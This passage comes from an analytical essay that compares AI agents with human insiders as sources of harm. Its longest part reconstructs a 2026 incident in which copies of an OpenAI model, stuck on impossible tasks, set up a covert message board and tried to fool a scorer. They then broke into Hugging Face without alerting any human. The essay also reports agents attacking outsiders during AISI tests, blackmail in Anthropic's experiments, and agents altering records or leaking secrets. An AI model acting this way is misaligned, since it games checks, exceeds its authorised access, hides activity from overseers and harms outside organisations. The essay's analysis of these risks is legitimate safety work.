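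An agent on the inside still has one advantage over the recipient of a leak. It can choose what to take before anything leaves. Suppose only three of the 50,000 files are valuable, and an insider can remove 100 without attracting attention. Someone who takes 100 at random has about a 0.6% chance of getting at least one of the three. An agent that has read all the files can take only those three, which won't set off an alarm that counts outgoing files.

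Something like this seems to have happened by accident on ClawdINT.com, a public site where AI agents post assessments of current events. In *When your AI agent publishes internal data*, Olejnik, who runs the site, describes an agent that apparently also had access to a security firm's internal intelligence platform. The agent found a relevant internal analysis there and published a well-written assessment that credited it correctly. Olejnik took the assessment down when someone from the firm asked. The agent only had to be good at picking out useful material, and didn't have to infer any secret.

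People can also select the files that matter, and an employee who doesn't know which ones those are can ask an AI assistant to find them. That employee has the same access and the same model as the agent, so selection gives an autonomous agent no clear advantage over a malicious employee with an assistant, though it gives both an advantage over an employee of ten years ago.

Agents can also disclose conclusions that no file permission covers, as human insiders always could. A secretary who keeps both calendars can work out that a deal is coming, and the bank relies on the secretary to realise that it is secret and say nothing. An employee who asks an assistant to compare the calendars can read the answer before passing it on, but nobody has that chance when an agent both draws the conclusion and sends the briefing. The agent may therefore be distinctive because it can disclose an inferred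 secret without any person knowing that there was one. That is a reason to worry about safeguards and responsibility more than about the type of harm.

### When the conclusion is wrong

A banker and a lawyer might be meeting about a lawsuit, an office lease or somebody's retirement party. How often an agent's inference is right depends heavily on how common the thing it is looking for really is, as Lermen and colleagues show for matching people to accounts:

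precision = correct matches ÷ (correct matches + wrong matches + matches for people who have no account there)

Suppose a system matches half of the people who have an account to the right one and 2% to the wrong one, and also falsely matches 2% of the people who have no account. If all 10,000 people in a search have an account, it produces 5,000 correct matches and 200 wrong ones, so 96% of its matches are correct. If only 100 of them have an account, it produces 50 correct matches, 2 wrong ones and 198 for people who have no account, so only 20% are correct. An agent that searches calendars for secret deals is in a situation like the second case, because most pairs of calendar entries have nothing to do with such a deal.

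A system can compensate by answering only when it is very sure. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a matching account, their system would still find about 9% of the people who could be found, with 90% of its matches correct. Wen and Li found a cruder version of the same trade-off. For six of the models they tested, only 18% to 45% of the suggested names were right, partly because a model could offer several names for one interview. Of the names those models marked as high-confidence, 89% to 97% were right. The filter worked less well on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was right 44% of the time when it rated its confidence "high" and was reliable only when it rated it "very high".

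Results on real data are also weaker. The best models in Wen and Li's tests identified about 48% of the people behind the synthetic interviews, all of whom had public web pages about them. When Wen and Li searched 1,250 real anonymised interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Even verified matches are researchers' judgements. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) notes that the participants never confirmed the identities in its tests, and reports that one model gave a different answer from its earlier one on the same day in 2 of 17 cases.

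Errors of this sort make a leaked conclusion less valuable than a leaked document. Suppose a trader would gain $100,000 by acting on a true tip about a merger and lose $30,000 by acting on a false one. A tip with a 20% chance of being true has an expected value of minus $4,000, so the trader should ignore it, while a tip with a 90% chance is worth $87,000. A stolen contract largely settles whether the merger is real. The line "the deal is moving" comes with no evidence or confidence rating, so the trader would have to find out how likely it is to be true.

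A wrong conclusion can still harm the person it is about. The employee in the expense report may have looked up non-compete agreements for a friend, and her manager may pass her over for promotion anyway.

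## Whether many copies do more harm than one insider or a small group

Running many copies of an AI model has three separate effects. First, the copies can repeat the same error. A manager who misreads an employee's web search harms one career, but a model that makes this mistake may harm somebody at each of the thousand firms that use it. Second, copies supply more labour, since a hundred agents can search a hundred places at once. Third, an agent might make further copies of itself without permission.

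### Failing together

Suppose 1,000 actors each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something harmful this year. On average, one of them will, whether or not their failures are correlated. As in the earlier example of 100 agents, correlation changes how likely the failures are to happen together.

| | Average number of failures | Chance of none | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 37% | About 1 in 9 million |
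| One-tenth of the risk shared | 1 | 41% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Perfectly correlated | 1 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000, and then all 1,000 fail |

In the middle row, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a shared flaw makes every actor fail, and each actor also has a separate risk of 9 in 10,000. Most of each actor's risk is still individual, yet ten or more failures are about 900 times as likely as they would be if the actors were independent. A firm therefore has reason to worry about shared flaws even if its agents usually fail separately.

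Real copies lie between the top and bottom rows. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. These were different models, so copies of a single model probably agree more often. However, the study measured wrong answers to exam questions, and the results may not carry over to harmful acts at work.

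People don't act independently of one another either. A bad instruction from head office can lead 1,000 employees to make the same mistake, and at Knight Capital a whole staff overlooked the same warning emails. Comparing 1,000 copies of an AI agent with 1,000 independent people therefore exaggerates the difference. It would be fairer to compare them with 1,000 people who had the same training and received the same instruction, though some of those people might still question it.

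### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face shows how copies can behave together. On 7 July, OpenAI restarted tests of how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. OpenAI says it had disabled some safeguards so the tests would show the models' full abilities. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was responsible for most of what followed. The company had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

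Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and on the evening of 8 July one left a request for help in an internal service that the agents shared. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how the service became a message board. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face.

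| Date (UTC) | Actions recovered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Agents take over a machine outside OpenAI and use it as a base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | One agent finds working Hugging Face credentials online and shares them |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Agents get into Hugging Face's internal systems, and hundreds more join |
| 12 July | 3,892 | The intrusion spreads, though many agents stop running at about 01:30 |
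| 13 July | 1,130 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |

The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days. They include only the actions Hugging Face managed to recover, mostly from logs on the outside machine.

Investigators differ somewhat on what the agents wanted. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's view that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' written reasoning, conclude that the main aim was to learn how the test was scored. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 were interested in the scoring and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Most of the agents seem to have been looking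 for both.

The loss was modest compared with the access the agents gained. OpenAI reports that they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets. They gained administrator-level access to some systems, obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. According to the summary that Schneier quotes, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the tests, and the only customer records they read were operational data about searches. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators.

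The agents' narrow aim helps explain the modest loss. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping what it could do. Agents with the same access and a destructive aim could have caused a much larger loss.

These agents were outsiders to Hugging Face, which had never given them legitimate access, but insiders at OpenAI, which had given them credentials for the internal service so that they could install software. They used those credentials to set up an earlier message board in May. On 4 July, before the attack, the volume of agent activity knocked the service out. On 19 July, agents used the service to get into more of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

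The case is therefore useful evidence about how copies coordinate, but it doesn't show how often an office agent with ordinary safeguards would join an attack. Wijk and colleagues note that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, so such coordination is not unique to OpenAI's models.

### Who joined and who did not

About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board did not take part in the attack. That figure makes the agents look more divided than they were, because the 1,200 include every agent that used the board over about five days, and many were not active while the attack was growing. Of the 533 agents that were active then and had been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined.

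Wijk and colleagues do not give a general explanation for why the few dozen agents stayed out. They describe one agent that refused because it considered the activity malicious. Another continued with the attack but held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that proposed it complied.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. These findings are approximate. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

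The 90% figure combines the effect of shared weights with that of persuasion, because about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the research model and the agents had been reading one another's messages. People also join in because others have. The agents' circumstances mattered too, since only a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched used the board, and those usually had impossible tasks.

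The clearest mistake the agents shared was about scoring. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. They could have submitted it for full marks, but they assumed that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI did not run, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

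This was a correlated failure, although the board helped to spread it. Adding agents made the mistake worse because each new agent did more work on the same false problem. A human team can also persuade itself of something untrue, but adding copies of the same model is an especially poor way to get a second opinion.

### What the extra agents contributed

A large group has the greatest advantage over a small one when only one member has to succeed. Suppose an agent working alone has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a way into a system on a given day. With five such agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%, and with 700 it is about 75%. If the successful agent shares what it found, all 700 can use it.

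The intrusion followed this pattern. One agent found the credentials on 10 July and discovered the first way into non-public data the next morning. Another was then the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's systems. Hundreds of others reproduced or extended these discoveries. According to OpenAI, agents had administrative access across several groups of machines less than 13 hours after they first ran commands on one worker.

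The 75% figure assumes that the agents search independently. If all 700 think of the same places to look, they do no better than one agent. So the similarity that makes copies fail together also reduces the benefit of having many, unless something gives them different starting points. On the message board, coordinating agents did this by assigning them different parts of the work. One agent issued roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods.

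Some of the work would have been impossible for a single agent, however long it ran. An agent stopped once it submitted its answer, so it could not learn what the scorer did next. The group got around this by having agents send information back as they finished, sometimes at the risk of failing their own task. One agent still had a very large budget left but agreed to end its run early after others urged it to. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it were very long-lived.

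The 700 agents duplicated work, overwrote each other's files and sometimes mistook one agent for another, so together they did less than 700 times as much useful work as one. Before one risky step, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none replied.

As a rough estimate, someone who takes one action a minute for eight hours a day takes 480 actions a day. At that rate, the 17,600 recovered actions would take one person about 37 working days, or a team of nine about four days. The agents did a great deal of other work that these records do not include, so nine is probably too low for the whole operation, but the estimate is still much closer to a small group than to 700 people.

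Hugging Face similarly says that autonomous tools lower the cost of running a "broad, patient, multi-stage campaign" and operate at machine speed. This leaves open whether a capable human team could have done the same. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* goes further, arguing that what was new was the attacker's speed and autonomy rather than its moves.

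The intrusion therefore better supports the narrower claim that copies make it easy to assemble a large group and keep it working through many failures. In judging that claim, the difficulty of assembling people matters as much as the number of agents. The intrusion does little to support the claim that copies cause a new type of harm. It also doesn't show harm a hundred times larger than a small group could cause, because the loss was limited and nobody knows what nine skilled people would have taken in the same four and a half days.

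### Recruiting people and keeping a secret

Human conspirators have to find others who are useful and willing. Suppose an employee needs four colleagues for a theft, and each person asked has a 10% chance of reporting the plan. The chance that at least one of the four reports it is 34%. With 50 people, the chance rises to 99.5%. An organiser can improve the odds by choosing carefully, but this takes time and may leave out somebody whose access the plan needs.

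On the message board, recruitment took almost no effort, and some agents joined as soon as they read about the plan. No recruit reported it to a human, partly because some of the few agents that considered alerting someone saw no obvious way to do it. Copies that reliably refused to join would make recruitment hard.

After recruitment, the group has to keep its secret. David Robert Grimes (2016), a physicist, modelled this in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. If the group stays the same size, his formula is:

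chance of exposure = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

Here N is the number of people who know the secret, t is the time in years, and p is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a year. Exposure becomes more likely as the group grows or as time passes. Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the Tuskegee syphilis study and a scandal over FBI forensic evidence. His lowest estimate, about 4 in a million, comes from the surveillance case, where he assumed that 30,000 people knew the secret and that it lasted about six years.

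With that value, a group that wants to keep the chance of exposure below 5% for five years can have at most about 2,500 members. If the secret has to last a century, the limit is about 125. Grimes wanted to test claims such as a faked moon landing, which would have required hundreds of thousands of people to keep quiet.

The model is little help in assessing a small group of insiders. It gives five people about a 1 in 50,000 chance of exposure in a year, and even 700 people only about a 1 in 25,000 chance over five days. Those odds are unreliable for a planned theft, because vetted staff who believe in their work are unlike colleagues who have just agreed to steal from their employer.

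The model itself is also open to objection. Grimes used only conspiracies that failed, and leaving out successful ones may make secrets look harder to keep than they are. But he counted 30,000 people as knowing about the surveillance, and if only a few hundred did, the risk per person was much higher than he estimated. He also treats everyone as equally likely to talk.

The formula gives odd results for very large groups. However large N is, the chance of exposure within a year never exceeds 63%, so a conspiracy that included everyone alive would still have a 37% chance of staying secret for that year. This hardly affects the small groups that matter here. For them, the difficulty of recruiting is a stronger reason than Grimes's model to think that people are harder to organise than copies.

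Once agents start, they do not necessarily keep secrets better than people do. Those on the board left tens of thousands of messages, and investigators could later read much of their reasoning. Five employees who planned a theft by talking over lunch would leave fewer records. But the agents' records did little to limit the harm, because OpenAI did not connect its agents to the intrusion until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

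### Copies that spread without permission

OpenAI started all the agents that used the message board, so the case involved many copies but does not show a model creating more of them. To replicate itself, a model would have to copy its weights to another machine and run them there. To keep them running, it would also need money or stolen computing power.

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tests these abilities separately, in 20 groups of tasks. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups, but on only nine when given the hardest versions. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports that success rates on its replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. These results come from controlled tests of parts of the job, and a model that can do most of the parts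 may still fail to complete the whole job because one missing step is enough to stop it.

Unauthorised copying would not by itself be a new type of harm. Schneier asks how the OpenAI case differs from the Morris worm, a program released by a graduate student in 1988 that spread to thousands of computers. The worm was tiny, while a capable model's weights take up a lot of storage and need expensive hardware to run.

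The hardware that copies need to run on limits how far they can spread. Suppose each copy makes one more every day and needs a machine that costs $20 an hour. After ten days, 1,024 copies would use about $490,000 of computing a day. Whoever pays for those machines has a strong reason to ask what they are doing. A smaller model on cheaper hardware would be easier to miss, but it would probably also be less capable.

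If replication did succeed, it would mainly make the agents harder to contain. A firm that runs 1,000 agents can switch them all off only if it knows where they are. Copies on other people's machines would keep running after the firm closed the original account, and each could have its own access. A dismissed employee who stole a password can also remain a threat, but as one person rather than 1,000 copies.

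### One repair for every copy

The main safety advantage of identical copies is that a developer may be able to correct them all at once. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 copies, and a flaw makes each one do something harmful once every 1,000 days on average. The firm then has about one incident a day. If the developer removes the flaw after ten days, the firm will have had about ten incidents and should have no more from that cause. If 1,000 employees each had a different bad habit, correcting one person would remove only a thousandth of the problem.

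This weakens the case that copies are worse over the long run, but a repair helps only if someone notices the flaw in time. If all the copies make a serious mistake on the same morning, a repair that afternoon can prevent only later mistakes. A faulty repair can also affect every copy at once, as when CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed many computers at the same time.

OpenAI's response shows the power and limits of acting on every copy. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work that used the research model's family and had locked away the weights. No employer could remove 700 human conspirators so completely. But OpenAI then found another version of the model still running, which it shut down on 29 July. Withdrawing the model was also much simpler than correcting its behaviour and putting it back to work would have been.

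OpenAI had made an earlier repair on 5 and 6 July, after the outage, when it replaced the shared service and removed the credentials that agents had used to leave messages. By 8 July, agents had found a new way to leave them. OpenAI notes that the research model had been in training while agents had access to the earlier board. The company had cleared the messages and closed the old route, but the model was still able and inclined to look for another.

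Correcting one model also does not undo what its copies have already done. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

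## How likely agents and people are to cause harm

The Hugging Face intrusion is poor evidence of how often agents cause harm in an ordinary office. Company surveys reflect ordinary work more closely, but most count incidents without measuring how much work people and agents did.

### Who causes the incidents

The Trellix survey of October 2026 covered 600 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Pogorelec reports that 587 of the companies had an insider incident. At those companies, employees and other trusted users caused 72% of incidents on average, 43% through carelessness or accident and 29% through deliberate abuse. AI or autonomous systems caused the other 28%.

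The average of companies' percentages can differ widely from agents' share of all incidents. If agents cause one of two incidents at one company and none of 98 at another, the average of 50% and 0% is 25%, although agents caused only 1% of the incidents. In the same Trellix survey, 95% of companies linked an agent or other autonomous system to at least one incident, but that doesn't show how many of those incidents were serious. Trellix sells security products, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

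The Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), which the security company DTEX sponsored, has no category for AI. It attributes 53% of incidents to negligence, 27% to malicious insiders and 20% to thieves using stolen credentials. Excluding the thieves, who are outsiders, negligence accounts for 66% of incidents. Trellix's equivalent figure, excluding AI, is 60%. The two surveys therefore roughly agree that people cause one and a half to two times as many incidents through carelessness as through malice.

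Ponemon puts the average cost of a negligent incident at $747,107, about the same as the $742,125 for a malicious one. If the same holds for agents, their incidents will not be less expensive just because they have no grievance.

All 354 organisations that Ponemon studied had suffered at least one material insider event, so its figures cannot be used to estimate how likely an organisation is to have one. Ponemon describes its percentages as shares of incidents, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* presents them as shares of cost.

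The surveys differ most on response time. Trellix's respondents said they needed about 15 hours to detect and respond to an incident, while Ponemon found that containment took 67 days on average. The two may be measuring different things, but the gap matters for the earlier argument about speed because slow containment gives a human thief time to narrow the agent's lead. In the example of an account that can open a million customer records, an agent took 333 times as many records as a person in 15 hours. Over 67 days, a person copying 200 records an hour around the clock would take about 322,000, and the agent would have only about three times as many because it cannot take more than the million.

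Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers a wider set of incidents, including attacks from outside. Verizon found internal actors in 12% of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, down from 18% a year earlier, and notes that many of these cases were mistakes or shortcuts rather than sabotage. In the executive summary, Verizon attributes 8% of breaches to miscellaneous errors and 3% to misuse of privileges, but reports a "human element" in 62%. The 62% also includes breaches in which attackers tricked people, so the same report could be quoted to show that people are behind most breaches or that insiders are behind one in eight.

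Errors made up 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition of Verizon's report and 8% in the 2026 edition. The share of errors also falls when outside attacks increase, so the drop does not show that people have become more careful. Verizon's data ends in October 2025, before the agent incidents of 2026, and its definition of an internal actor lists employees, contractors, interns and other staff. The data therefore cannot be used to check Trellix's 28%.

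### From a share to a rate

Converting a share of incidents into a rate requires knowing the exposure of people and of agents, such as how many actions each group takes. A hypothetical employee who takes 20,000 actions a year and makes a harmful error once in every 100,000 causes 0.2 incidents a year, or one every five years. If the firm's agents together take 10 million actions a year and make a harmful error once in every million, they cause 10 incidents a year. The agents are ten times safer per action, but together they cause fifty times as many incidents as the employee.

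To cause no more incidents than that one employee, the agents could err only once in 50 million actions, which is 1/500 of the employee's error rate. But the comparison changes if the agents replace people, because 500 employees doing the same work would have caused 100 incidents.

The agents' share of incidents depends on how many people work alongside them, even when nobody's error rate changes:

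| Employees | Incidents a year from people | Incidents a year from agents | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 83% |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 5% |

At a firm with 50 employees, the employees as a group are as likely to cause harm as the agents. A smaller firm running the same agents would conclude that agents are its main problem, and a larger one would conclude that people are.

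Trellix's 28% is just as hard to interpret, because Pogorelec's account of the survey doesn't include how many actions agents and people took. If agents took 28% of all actions at the companies surveyed, they caused incidents as often per action as people did. If they took 5%, each of their actions was about seven times as likely as a person's to cause an incident. If they took 80%, each was about a tenth as likely.

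Some data on people does give rates. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* cites Harmonic Security's finding that 4.37% of the prompts and 22% of the files that employees gave to generative AI tools contained confidential company information. The prompt figure is about one in 23, compared with one error in 100,000 actions in the example. But many of those prompts may have done no harm, and some employers allow staff to put confidential information into approved tools. A human error rate therefore depends heavily on which actions one counts.

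It is also not always clear whether a person or an AI is to blame. TechTarget repeats a story from Rob Juncker of Mimecast about an employee who gave a research agent their own credentials. The agent copied the organisation's entire file store to a cloud account and kept running after the employee left, because the IT department had not disabled the login. A survey respondent could put that incident under careless people or under AI. If many incidents are like this one, the split between 43% and 28% depends partly on how security chiefs choose to assign blame.

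In another of Juncker's stories, a company let agents run its marketing without human oversight, and they emailed customer data to the wrong clients and copied competitors on messages. He doesn't name the company, and such anecdotes cannot show how often marketing agents make these mistakes.

### Unsanctioned actions under test

Tests can show how often agents misbehave, because researchers know how many times they ran them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a hacking challenge in a simulated network, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet, which occurred in 10 of the runs (8%).

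| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 8% rate describes none of the models well. The absence of incidents in 44 runs also offers only limited reassurance, because models that misbehaved in one run out of 15 would still have about a 5% chance of producing that result.

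In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of noticing, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not finish without going beyond its task, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were sound. OpenAI told Axios that the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use" (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). AISI agrees, and says it cannot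 yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

The 10 runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. A rate per run also differs greatly from a rate per action. If each run had involved 1,000 actions, which is only a guess, 19 unsanctioned actions would be about one in 6,400. AISI did not report giving the same challenge to human testers, so its figures cannot show whether people would have kept to the rules more often. Most professional testers know that attacking strangers would risk their careers and possibly prosecution.

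Newer models do not always behave better. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

### The blackmail experiment and its successors

In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on what it called agentic misalignment. Models from several developers worked as email agents at fictional companies. In one scenario, the agent read that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. In another, it could send confidential files to a competitor. VentureBeat reported that leading models used blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs in the harshest version of the test.

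These percentages describe what models did after researchers had given them a motive, a victim and few other ways to reach their goal, though people sometimes quote them as if they described office agents. The experiment did not measure how often agents face such a situation. If only one agent in a million ever faced it, and 96% of those agents resorted to blackmail, the chance that any given agent blackmails someone would be about one in a million.

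The 96% figure is also out of date for models from Anthropic, which ran the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic changed its safety training because of the results. Anthropic says no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in this evaluation, where Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate sometimes reached 96%.

A perfect score could mean that the models have become more trustworthy or that they have learnt to handle a famous test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran both scenarios on models from several developers. All of them refused to send the files to a competitor, and in the blackmail scenario they either refused or gave answers that broke off before a decision. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. Anthropic has since looked more widely for failures in simulated workplaces and found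 agents altering records, hiding a change to code and mislabelling a transcript. These acts are less dramatic than blackmail but might be harder for a company to notice.

On the blackmail test, the rate for one developer's models fell from 96% to zero in about five months, so no single rate can be assumed to hold for AI agents in general. A new model could also raise an agent's rate just as suddenly. Human error rates do not usually change that fast.

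### Confidential data in ordinary office tasks

Most office agents will never face a plan to shut them down, but they will often have to decide what to leave out of an email. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 125 simulated office tasks. In each, an agent searched through emails, meeting notes and similar material, then wrote to a particular recipient. The material normally contained four items the recipient needed and four the recipient shouldn't see. An item to withhold might be the price at which the agent's own side would walk away from a negotiation.

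| Model | Tasks with a sensitive disclosure | Needed items passed on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the least, but it also left out almost half of what the recipients needed. Among the nine models, those that passed on more useful information also tended to disclose more secrets. An employer who chose an agent by its disclosure rate alone might get one that keeps secrets because it shares too little information to do the job well.

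The disclosure rate again depends on what is counted. GPT-5 disclosed something sensitive in 27.8% of tasks, but it disclosed only 11.2% of the sensitive items. It also disclosed something more often in messages to superiors (36%) than in messages to outsiders (16.7%). Telling a manager too much is usually less harmful than telling a competitor, so many of these disclosures would do a real firm little harm.

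An agent can also collect information it doesn't need, even if it never passes it on. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) found that all ten agents it tested collected data outside the scope of their task, at rates from 6.8% for a small Llama model to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks generally collected more of this data. *AgentLeak* (2026), a set of 1,000 scenarios for groups of agents, examines the messages agents send one another, where private data can spread without appearing in the final answer. A test that checks only the final answer would miss both problems.

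Qiao and colleagues found a rate of 88.6% for conclusions drawn from several sources, which is higher than any of the disclosure rates in CI-Work. All these tests deliberately expose the agent to sensitive material, so the risk in practice depends heavily on how often an agent encounters it. If one message in 100 involved the kind of choice that Fu and colleagues set up, GPT-5's 27.8% rate would mean about one disclosure in 360 messages. The agent would match the clerk imagined earlier, who sends something confidential to the wrong person once in 10,000 messages, if it faced that choice only once in about 2,800 messages.

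Fu and colleagues had people check which items were sensitive, but did not have them do the tasks. The checkers agreed with the labels 82.5% to 95% of the time. Human assistants would probably not score zero on the test either, because people do not fully agree on what counts as a secret, but a comparison with agents needs their actual score. The models are also dated, since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the blackmail results show how much can change in a few months.

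### The damage one person can do

Counting incidents gives a mistyped address the same weight as a disaster, and people have caused some of the worst disasters. In February 2022, a British defence official working on applications from Afghans to move to Britain emailed a spreadsheet outside the authorised government systems. The official thought the file covered about 150 people, but it contained the details of nearly 19,000 applicants, many of whom had worked with British forces and feared the Taliban.

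The Ministry of Defence did not find out until August 2023, about 18 months later, when someone posted part of the list on Facebook. The government then set up a secret scheme to relocate people at risk, which the ministry later expected to cost about £850 million. That is more than a thousand times Ponemon's average for a negligent incident. If one careless incident in 1,000 cost that much, the average cost would more than double.

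The spill needed neither speed nor numbers. The official had access to the whole list and sent it once.

Deliberate leaks by American insiders involved far more documents. Pistillo and colleagues cite Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden as insiders who had authorised access to what they took. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, is a more recent example.

| Insider | What they took or shared | Time until discovery |
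|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning, army analyst | More than 700,000 documents | A few months, in 2010 |
| Edward Snowden, National Security Agency contractor | About 1.5 million documents, by a congressional committee's count | Nearly a year, to June 2013 |
| Jack Teixeira, airman | Hundreds of documents | More than a year, to April 2023 |

The committee's figure for Snowden covers everything he copied, but journalists published only a small part of it. He used software to collect files automatically, so even the largest of these human leaks relied partly on machine speed. The costs are harder to estimate than in the British case, because much of the damage was to intelligence sources and diplomatic relations, and there was no relocation scheme with a known cost.

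In all four cases, the authorities learnt of the loss from outside. An online acquaintance reported Manning, journalists published what Snowden gave them, and reporters noticed Teixeira's documents after they had spread from a private chat group. An actor does not need to be fast to cause harm if nobody is watching. OpenAI took 54 days to document its agent's access to the Medicare portal, which is quick by comparison.

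None of the agent incidents described so far did nearly as much damage as the Afghan spreadsheet. This is only weak evidence that agents are less likely than people to cause a catastrophe, because the few human cases occurred over decades, while companies have used agents widely for only a couple of years.

### Whether the two are equally likely to cause harm

Nobody has shown that agents and people are equally likely to cause harm with a single action. AISI and Fu and colleagues measured agents in situations designed to bring out failures, while Harmonic measured one careless habit among employees. The answer probably varies with the type of mistake. The agents of 2025 look worse than people at judging who should see what, since a competent human assistant who disclosed something confidential in a quarter of such messages would soon lose the job. But agents may well be better at typing an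 address correctly.

A busy AI agent is probably more likely than a single employee to cause at least one incident in a year. An agent that takes 50 times as many actions would have to be almost exactly 50 times as careful to be equally likely to cause one, which would be a coincidence. The evidence does not suggest that agents are that much more careful than people. An agent that drafts only two letters a week is probably less likely than an employee to cause an incident.

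The claim that agents are about as likely as people to cause harm holds up best for whole organisations. At the large companies in Trellix's survey, AI caused 28% of incidents and careless people caused 43%, which is close enough to make the claim fair in 2026, though it may not stay fair for long. If those companies gave their agents twice as much work, and the agents' error rate and the number of human incidents stayed the same, agents would cause 56 incidents for every 43 caused by careless people.

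## Whether safeguards built for employees work on agents

An employer can dismiss an employee who keeps disclosing secrets. Few employers have to, partly because employees know they could lose their jobs. Many safeguards against insiders depend on people having something to lose, so it is unclear which of them still work on an AI agent.

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, sort safeguards by when they apply. Pre-trust measures come before an organisation gives someone access, in-trust measures apply while the person has it, and foundations such as governance and culture support both. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reports that guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) instead focuses on capability, opportunity and motivation as the necessary precursors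 of malign behaviour, so removing any one of them should prevent it.

Seven common safeguards fit the two schemes roughly like this:

| Safeguard | When it applies | What it mainly limits |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Before access | Motivation |
| Fear of dismissal or prosecution | During access | Motivation |
| Colleagues' disapproval | Throughout, as part of the culture | Motivation |
| A second person's sign-off | During access | Opportunity |
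| Narrow permissions | During access | Opportunity |
| Activity records | During access | Opportunity, and motivation in people who fear discovery |
| Removal of access | During access, or at its end | Opportunity |

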